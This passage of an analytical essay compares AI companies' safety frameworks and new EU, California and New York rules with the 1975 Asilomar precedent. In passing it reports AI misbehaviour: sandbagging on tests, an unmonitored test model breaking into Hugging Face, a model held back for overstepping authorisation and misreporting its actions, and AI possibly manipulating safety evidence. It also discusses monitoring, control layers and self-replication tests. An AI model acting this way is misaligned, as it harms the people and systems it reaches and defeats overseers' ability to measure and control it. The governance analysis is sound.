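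Anthropic openly limited the scope of the document, but it also explained how it had chosen the dangers to test for. It picked those it expected soonest and thought it could test for reasonably well. Measurability was thus one of its two criteria, and critics of Asilomar had long alleged that experts select hazards this way. The other criterion, urgency, is a good reason to start with some dangers before others.

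### From a test to permission

A model reached Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for autonomy if it showed an early ability to survive and spread without human help, for example by obtaining money and computing power. Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test for this, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that spread itself across a small network of almost undefended computers.

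The model got ten attempts at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, and a single success counted as a pass. If the attempts are independent and the model has a probability *p* of succeeding at each, then

chance of passing the task = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds only one time in ten would pass about 65 per cent of the time. Anthropic made the test this sensitive because it expected that someone could easily make such a model more reliable. The model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the five tasks, meaning three or more.

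Testing also had to happen early enough. Anthropic promised to test a model every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in technique. Anthropic aimed to set the warning sign so that the danger would begin only after a further sixfold increase. Suppose the warning sign appears at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A test at 99 units would show nothing, but the next test, at 396, would show the warning sign before the danger begins. This works only if Anthropic has correctly estimated the gap between the warning sign and the danger.

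What happened after a positive test depended on the safeguards:

- If the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a new test, update the policy and continue.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
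- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would also have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it. The company could release the model only if they failed.

Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to any of this, although it consulted outside specialists about the tests. Its board approved changes to the policy after consulting a trust that also helped govern the company. No one had to show that a more powerful model was worth building, either. Anthropic described the aim as "to safely enable their use with appropriate precautions", so control of the hazard was the condition for going ahead, as in 1975. Anthropic did take the possibility of stopping seriously, and promised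 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### Where the laboratory comparison fails

The highest biosafety levels are for germs that scientists already know, whereas Anthropic acknowledged that its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". Biosafety levels also stop at four, while Anthropic's scale has no top level. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, worries that such a scale could create false confidence that safeguards will always keep up with abilities. Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind partly answers this concern.

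A more basic difference is that biologists tried to keep their organisms inside the laboratory, while AI companies sell access to their models. The rough formula for recombinant DNA started from the chance that an organism would escape. A released model is meant for outsiders to use, and the harm depends heavily on what they try to do with it. Anthropic therefore separated "containment" risks, which come from theft or escape of the model, from "deployment" risks, which come from its use.

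AI also lacks a good equivalent of Sydney Brenner's weakened bacteria, which let optimists and pessimists agree in 1975. The closest is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. But Anthropic wrote that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove this training for less than 1 per cent of the original cost of training. Brenner's idea would not have reassured people if weakened bacteria could have been restored that cheaply.

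Partly effective containment is also of little use against extreme hazards. Grace imagined an organism that escapes about once a month and a precaution that halves the risk. The precaution is very useful if the organism causes stomach aches, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, the precaution delays that by only about a month.

The biologists paused before writing their rules, whereas Anthropic wrote its rules while selling Claude 2. The policy did not change Claude 2's permitted uses, and Anthropic promised to pause only if a later model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Unlike the biologists, who made no exception for rivals, Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

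Berg had told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests became involved. The astronomer Martin Rees likewise suspected that competition would make a voluntary agreement harder than in 1975. However, Grace found that biotechnology companies had followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money for safety, though a public agency had written those guidelines.

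### What the Bletchley summit left out

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. It limited the agenda to the most capable AI systems and focused on deliberate misuse and loss of human control, which were also the two sources of catastrophe in Anthropic's policy.

The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* repeated the company's promise to pause and its focus on catastrophes. In remarks for the summit, Anthropic compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. The government had meanwhile proposed its own practices for "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the title of Anthropic's policy. Influence went both ways, since Anthropic had credited emerging British, European and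 American proposals when it published the policy.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, argued in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was a closed event preoccupied with remote dangers. They said it shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, similarly argued in London on the opening day that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm can be an existential threat to the person affected.

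The organisers said in advance that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses. They thought existing international bodies and national institutions were better placed to handle these problems, and that a short meeting could achieve more on dangers that governments had barely discussed together. This is a reasonable argument for a narrow agenda, provided that those other bodies had the power to act. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the summit's declaration also acknowledged that fairness, privacy and bias needed to be addressed, so they did not treat the agenda as a complete list.

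In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Jack Stilgoe, who had criticised the 2017 principles, compared the Bletchley summit with the biologists' 1975 meeting. He thought the crucial fact about that earlier meeting was that the people it would govern had set its agenda. The comparison is only partly fair to Bletchley, where companies had a prominent place but an elected government had called the meeting and chosen its subject.

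### From one company's policy to sixteen promises

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework covered four types of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. It graded each from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards kept every risk at medium or below, and would develop it further only if they kept every risk at high or below.

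OpenAI's framework included persuasion, a threat to politics, alongside weapons and computer failures. A model reached the high level if it could match the persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent", since it might then dramatically affect elections. This counts against the claim that the first frameworks covered only physical disasters. But the framework still addressed the political harm only through an ability that testers could grade. OpenAI later moved persuasion out of the framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

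OpenAI (2023) conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and planned a continuing search for unknown dangers. It described pausing as "the last resort". The chief executive or a designee would make the final decisions, and the board could reverse them. An advisory group would assess the evidence, but company leaders appointed its members and could act without them.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), had signed the 2017 principles as a professor at Berkeley. She stressed then that robots would optimise whatever people told them to, so people had to specify the world they actually wanted. The framework was more limited and set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and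 AI research itself (Google DeepMind, 2024).

DeepMind's framework was six pages long, and an early critic titled a summary of it *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. According to that summary, the company planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a safety margin of at least sixfold. In the earlier example, a test at 99 units would be followed by one at 594, just below the dangerous level of 600. Anthropic's fourfold interval left more room for error.

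Kasirzadeh mainly objects to the words "directly caused" in these policies. AI could contribute to a catastrophe by setting off an arms race between countries, or by slowly destroying trust in democratic institutions. Several models together might also cause harm that none could cause alone. A company that tests one model at a time for direct harm will miss all of these dangers. Kasirzadeh also asks who gave companies the authority to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe. But she concedes that tracing such long chains of causes would be enormously complex, and that simulations of models interacting might not match the real world. The companies' choice was convenient for them, but the dangers they left out were also much harder to test for.

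Governments took up the new approach quickly. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 13 more companies promised to publish frameworks before a meeting in Paris the following February, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind brought the total to 16. The Seoul commitments called for companies to manage the risks of their most advanced systems effectively, be accountable for developing them safely, and be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

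The companies had made these promises to governments in public, which was more than signatories of the 2017 principles had done. But the commitments were voluntary, and there was no common standard of acceptable risk, so each company set its own. When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that October, it had come to think that such rules should be "exportable".

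## 2025–2026: What AI company frameworks count as a risk

By 2025 enough companies had published safety frameworks for outsiders to compare them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that had proposed such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies. All twelve explained how they would update their policies, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not set conditions for halting development.

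The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, acknowledged in 2025 that these frameworks address a narrow subset of AI's risks. Limiting the scope requires that kind of openness, which counts in the companies' favour, but how they chose the subset is a harder question.

### Five companies' lists

Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but was still judging models by the existing thresholds in September. The rows for Meta and Microsoft describe versions from February 2025, which those companies may have revised since. "Misaligned" AI means AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

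| Company and version | Risks with thresholds | Risks it only watches | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Automated research outside AI, for example in energy, robotics and weapons | No separate threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; self-replication; hiding abilities during tests; undermining safeguards | Persuasion |
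| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Lower "tracked" levels in some areas, which prompt earlier checks | None of the main hazards in the other rows |
| Meta (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Whatever its periodic threat reviews turn up | Loss of control over AI |
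| Microsoft (February 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | None listed | Persuasion |

None of the five sets a threshold for job loss or discrimination. Beyond that, they disagree more than one might expect of companies that build similar products. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. Cyberattack is the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at its highest level of danger, yet Anthropic has no separate threshold for it. (Anthropic does take the danger seriously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses cyberattacks as a leading example of misuse.)

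These differences are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the available tests determine which risks companies list. All five companies could use much the same tests, so if this were true, their lists should match. Each company seems to have framed the problem first, by choosing what counts as an AI risk, and then looked for ways to measure what it had chosen.

### How a risk gets in

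OpenAI has the most explicit entry rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet five criteria, and that meeting four is not enough. In outline, the harm must be:

- plausible, so that somebody can trace a path from the capability to the harm;
- measurable, so that testers can build evaluations that closely track the potential for harm;
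- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new, so that people could not already cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel it at once or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Meta had published nearly the same criteria two months earlier, but without requiring that a risk be measurable. Under that requirement, a risk formally counts only if experts can test for it.

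The clearest example of a risk set aside because it is hard to measure is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that could hide a dangerous ability would undermine every other threshold in OpenAI's framework. But the better a model is at sandbagging, the harder the sandbagging is to measure. OpenAI therefore studies it as a "research category", which has no threshold and so triggers no required safeguards.

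There is a decent argument for the rule, since a threshold that nobody can test might never trigger anything, or might trigger whenever an executive felt worried. But companies could instead assume that a model has crossed the threshold until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI did something like this in December 2025, when it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. So a company can act on a danger before its tests are conclusive, at least when the danger is already on the list.

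Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to explain in it how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Its policy lists a minimum set. One item is AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic narrows its evaluation to AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Its better reason is that faster AI research could soon bring about all the other dangers.

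A model crosses this threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Double" here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year companies use three times as much computing power for training and their methods become three times as efficient. Then

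one ordinary year = 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

two ordinary years in one = 9 × 9 = 81 times

The second figure is much larger than the 18 that doubling 9 would give. Anthropic compares the observed rate with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI. Nobody can measure that expected rate, so the threshold looks precise but depends on an educated guess about what would have happened without that help.

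This comes close to what critics mean by narrowing, because Anthropic uses a test of productivity in a laboratory to address a worry about power between countries. However, the company explains the substitution openly and has left the wider worry in the text, so anyone can hold the company to it.

### A pathogen and a payroll

This comparison applies OpenAI's five criteria to two risks: help with a biological weapon and large-scale job loss. OpenAI has not published a comparison like this, and several of the entries are debatable.

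| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Large-scale job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: someone with basic training follows the model's advice | Yes: employers use models in place of staff |
| Measurable | Partly: testers can compare the model's laboratory advice with an expert's | Partly: testers can compare the model's work with a professional's |
| Severe | Yes | Probably, by the money standard |
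| Net new | Yes, if the person could not have done it with 2021 tools | Probably: automation is old, but not at this scale or cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no |

On severity, suppose that 5 million people lose jobs paying $50,000 a year and find no other work:

5,000,000 × $50,000 = $250 billion a year

An economist could object that this isn't all damage, since customers and shareholders gain from cheaper work. Under this Kaldor–Hicks reasoning, also used in the climate debate, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers.

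The difference in measurability between job losses and attacks is not clear-cut. OpenAI itself published a test in 2025, called GDPval, that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Testers can't tell from a high score how many employers will dismiss people, but they also can't tell from a high score on laboratory questions how many people will attempt an attack. In both cases they measure what the model can do and then guess what people will do with it.

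Job loss does not meet the last criterion. It usually happens over months or years, and governments can respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. It makes sense to treat an epidemic differently, because nobody can bring back its victims if a company misjudges a pathogen. Still, these remedies may never reach a particular worker, and very fast layoffs could happen before a legislature can respond.

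So OpenAI doesn't exclude job loss just because experts cannot measure it, and job loss is a weaker example of narrowing than sandbagging is. Ignorance doesn't explain the omission, though, because trade unionists had complained at the time of the Bletchley summit, well over a year before OpenAI wrote these criteria, that remote dangers were crowding out workers' concerns.

### Who approves the documents

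Company staff write the frameworks and company leaders approve them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before broad deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's leaders make decisions with advice from an internal group.

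An AI company judges its own model with no rival to challenge its claims, whereas researchers from rival fields at Asilomar could at least challenge one another's.

Anthropic gives outsiders a fairly detailed role. Its external reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete Risk Report and may publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and if the public version omits so much that readers could not judge it for themselves. (The trust can also ask for a review at other times.)

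The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. The chief executive and the scaling officer approve the report before sending it to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so a serious objection could appear about five weeks after the decision it concerns. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes to complete reviews before the board looks at a report. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like an employee's. They should notice problems much sooner, but access alone doesn't let them block a release.

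OpenAI's planned Frontier Risk Council would bring in "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners", according to Coulton's report. Asilomar lacked this kind of expertise. These specialists would help OpenAI deal with a hazard already on its list, but they are less likely to suggest a different list.

The evidence on who took part therefore supports the critics. Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations in confidence and requires outsiders to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures. It has no procedure for workers elsewhere, customers or legislators to add a risk. Anthropic more or less concedes the point when it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether every leading developer's safety arguments are adequate.

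### When a safeguard becomes a permit

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy explicitly tied permission to deploy a model to control of its risks. The company could deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold if it had put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

OpenAI's rules work in a similar way. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at Critical, the highest level, for the first time. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for Astra's release, much as the biologists of 1975 moved riskier experiments to better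 laboratories.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI also had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. About sixteen months later, the company had a model that might require such a response.

Anthropic's newer policy also requires each Risk Report to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and if so why. Nobody at Asilomar had to defend an experiment's value. In principle, Anthropic could now find that even a model with strong safeguards wasn't worth releasing.

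The people who weigh the benefits also run the company that expects the revenue. When Anthropic justifies a decision partly by what its competitors are doing, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. This reasoning is circular because it counts staying at the front of the race as a benefit of staying there. The board and the trust must explicitly approve such a decision, so it gets at least a second review.

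Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He long ago rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Because developers can change the odds, he writes, the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". This is more careful than the position Jasanoff and her co-authors attribute to experts, which is to stop asking "whether" at all. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this makes a failure of control the only stated reason for stopping. Even a good argument that people don't want the technology, or don't want these companies to own it, would not meet that condition.

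### Damage that adds up

In 2024, Kasirzadeh complained that the frameworks leave out indirect and cumulative harm. Anthropic has since changed its wording. Its current definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and no longer sets a minimum number of deaths. One of its thresholds also covers sabotage that merely raises the odds of a later catastrophe, such as an AI tampering with its successor's training.

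The definition of risk has widened more than the thresholds have. For example, millions of people coming to rely on AI for political news would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Part of the problem is that harms below a threshold can add up to a total above it. Suppose a hundred AI products each cause $3 billion of damage. Each is far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI calls severe, but together they cause $300 billion. A company that assesses only its own models will miss most of this damage and can truthfully report that its own share is small.

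Companies can reply that a framework is a tool for deciding what to do with a particular model, and that no test of one model shows how a hundred products will affect a society. Anthropic adds that it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and that it wants its framework to stay focused on the worst dangers. This is a good reason to keep job loss out of a document about when to restrict a model, but not a reason to study job loss less.

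The other reply is about authority, and I think critics have been too quick to pass over it.

 

Kasirzadeh worries about companies deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe. The same worry applies to asking their executives to decide how many job losses a country should accept. But companies affect employment every time they release a model, whether or not their frameworks mention it. A company could publish forecasts of job losses on the same schedule as its other risk reports, and let outsiders criticise them, without claiming any right to decide how many losses are acceptable.

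### Danger that care may not remove

Other critics think the companies have picked some of the right dangers but are far too confident about controlling them. MIRI, which studied the Asilomar precedent in 2015, now argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, and wants an international halt to its development. If MIRI is right, matching safeguards to capability levels won't work at the upper levels, because adequate safeguards for them don't exist.

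Amodei holds that "with the right choices, we can make" the risks "very small". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz describes Amodei's view as the theory that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

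An incident in 2026 gives the sceptics some support. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A framework that ties safeguards to measured ability can leave an available safeguard unused whenever the measurement is too low.

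OpenAI then required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent extra computing power. The system samples every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This is an expensive and serious response, but 30 minutes is a long time when the software can already break into another company's systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much of a safety argument can depend on a problem being absent. Its authors conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". If it did exist, they consider it only "somewhat likely" that their safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first phrase means a 2 per cent chance and the second a 60 per cent chance:

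chance of misalignment that safeguards would not contain = 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8 per cent

These figures don't account for whether the model would ever try to do harm, so most of the reassurance comes from the belief that it isn't badly misaligned. If that belief were wrong, the 40 per cent failure rate would matter a great deal. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind such assessments and might manipulate the evidence, so readers should probably not rely heavily on that review.

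The companies can fairly answer that they don't promise certainty. Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee results with a technology that may learn to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, from sealed test environments to monitoring after release. If three layers each miss one attempt in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Sceptics would dispute that independence, since a model that understands how its overseers work might get past every layer for the same reason.

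Much of this disagreement depends on whether failures will start small. If they do, the companies can learn from each new model before the stakes rise, as they did from the Hugging Face breach. If the first serious failure comes from a system that people can no longer correct, the companies will learn from it too late to use what they learn. Neither side can settle this by testing current models.

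Mowshowitz thinks the frameworks are too optimistic about control, but he concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts", which the frameworks omit. These two complaints are compatible because the one about control applies mostly to future systems, while the one about omitted harms applies mostly to current ones.

### Do the frameworks hold anyone back?

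*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. People had expected it in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to the model doing worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within what it was authorised to do and the other about reporting the actions it had taken.

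This is good evidence that a company will hold back a finished product, but it is less clear that the framework was the reason. Neither evaluation clearly belongs to any of OpenAI's three tracked categories, and in the 2025 version only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Perhaps OpenAI applied the framework through the cyber category, or perhaps it applied standards it had never published in the framework. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

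The August pause was more closely connected to the framework. After finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold. It announced the rewrite of the framework at the same time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this.

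Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's leaders chose these steps voluntarily in November 2026, so the steps don't show what its policy would force less willing leaders to do.

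The revisions mostly point the other way. Anthropic originally promised to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

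Its argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. A rough sum shows what this requires. Suppose three companies each run an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe:

all three continue: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

one stops: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 per cent

In this example, the careful company's pause lowers the total risk unless it makes the other two companies more dangerous. For the pause to do no good, each rival's risk would have to rise by half, to 1.5 per cent, which would bring the total back to about 3 per cent. That might happen if the careful company had been supplying its rivals' safety methods or raising their standards, but it's a large effect to assume. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

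In 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AiNews reports. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Without such conditions, each company could cite another's weaker rules to justify weakening its own.

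Some revisions have made the rules stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company's latest version starts assessing certain dangers earlier and strengthens protection against insiders and well-funded thieves. Anthropic added external review and the weighing of benefits in the same period that it gave up its general promise to pause.

The 1976 NIH guidelines were weakened by the lack of a clear procedure for revision, whereas AI companies can revise their frameworks too easily. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so outsiders can see what has changed and object, but the board can adopt the change anyway.

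## 2025–2026: What lawmakers took from the company frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. New York has passed a very similar law, and the European Union asks companies for the same kind of document in its code of practice. Lawmakers thus adopted the main tool companies had used to regulate themselves, though in Europe they partly tied it to a different idea of risk.

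### Three definitions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Companies can refuse to sign the code but must still obey the Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), from September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both deal with "catastrophic risk" instead.

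The table draws on copies of the relevant part of the European code (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) and of the Californian law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and on a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | EU code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
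|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Size of harm | No number; a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and certain crimes by unsupervised AI; AI that evades control | Same as California |
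| Duty | Write and follow a framework; send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Write, follow and publish a framework, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

An "operation" here is a single arithmetic step. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is well above the European threshold but only halfway to the American one. The Act's rules for these models came into force in August 2025 and were due to apply from August 2026, with some transitional exceptions, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

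American legislators set much lower numbers than the companies did, so they clearly didn't copy the companies' figures. California's financial threshold, for example, is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

Lawmakers did keep the kinds of event the companies had named, and that list limits the law more than its numerical thresholds do. Suppose a model gives hospitals bad advice about a drug and 300 patients die. That is far more than the 50 people in SB 53's threshold, but the deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if they all came from one incident, because bad medical advice is not among the dangers the law names. An election swung by a model that deceived voters would not count either, nor would mass layoffs.

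### What Europe added

Every company that signs the European code must assess four dangers, including harmful manipulation, which covers persuading or deceiving large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months earlier, so the code requires more on this subject than the company had chosen to do.

A signatory also has to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters gave examples that appear in hardly any company framework, including discrimination, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-human beings. The signatory lists the risks, studies each one and keeps those that are systemic. It then writes scenarios for the systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe those risks are, and decides whether they are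 acceptable.

A signatory must define measurable levels of capability for the four named dangers, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if such levels are unsuitable. It therefore can't drop a threat to fundamental rights merely because nobody has a test for it, as it could under OpenAI's entry rule.

A company could still argue that discrimination doesn't qualify as a systemic risk, because a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and older software also discriminates against job applicants. The drafters included this condition for a sensible reason, to avoid burdening ordinary developers. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

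Outsiders will find it hard to check how companies use this discretion. The AI Office receives the whole framework within five working days of its approval, but the public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it helps assess or reduce systemic risks. The code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If the unit stays small, companies will probably decide for themselves how much weight to give the wider list.

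The code does cover some harms that a company failed to anticipate, but only after they happen. If a signatory's model leads to a death, the signatory must report it within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. For a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the limit is 15 days. A signatory would therefore have to report the 300 hospital deaths to a European regulator even if no one had listed bad medical advice as a systemic risk.

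### Who wrote the European code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The title page lists three chairs for the safety chapter: Matthias Samwald, who led the group on assessing risk; the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on governance. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society joined the wider process. Unlike most other participants, the companies also had separate workshops with the chairs.

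The first draft, in November 2024, sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*. The draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. Civil society groups and several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected that protecting fundamental rights now looked optional. The final version requires companies to draw on the wider list when they search for risks, but only the original four dangers automatically count as systemic risks.

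Some companies wanted the code to require much less. Meta refused to sign the final version and complained that it went beyond the Act. The drafters had already dropped numerical performance indicators by the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models. The final code's chapter on these models has ten, though that doesn't necessarily make it less demanding.

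The clearest sign of narrowing in the European case is that the drafters demoted discrimination between drafts. Participants had raised the subject, and the drafters had initially included it. But critics had time to study a public draft, unlike the participants at Asilomar in 1975, and they regained part of what they had lost.

### How California's bill shrank

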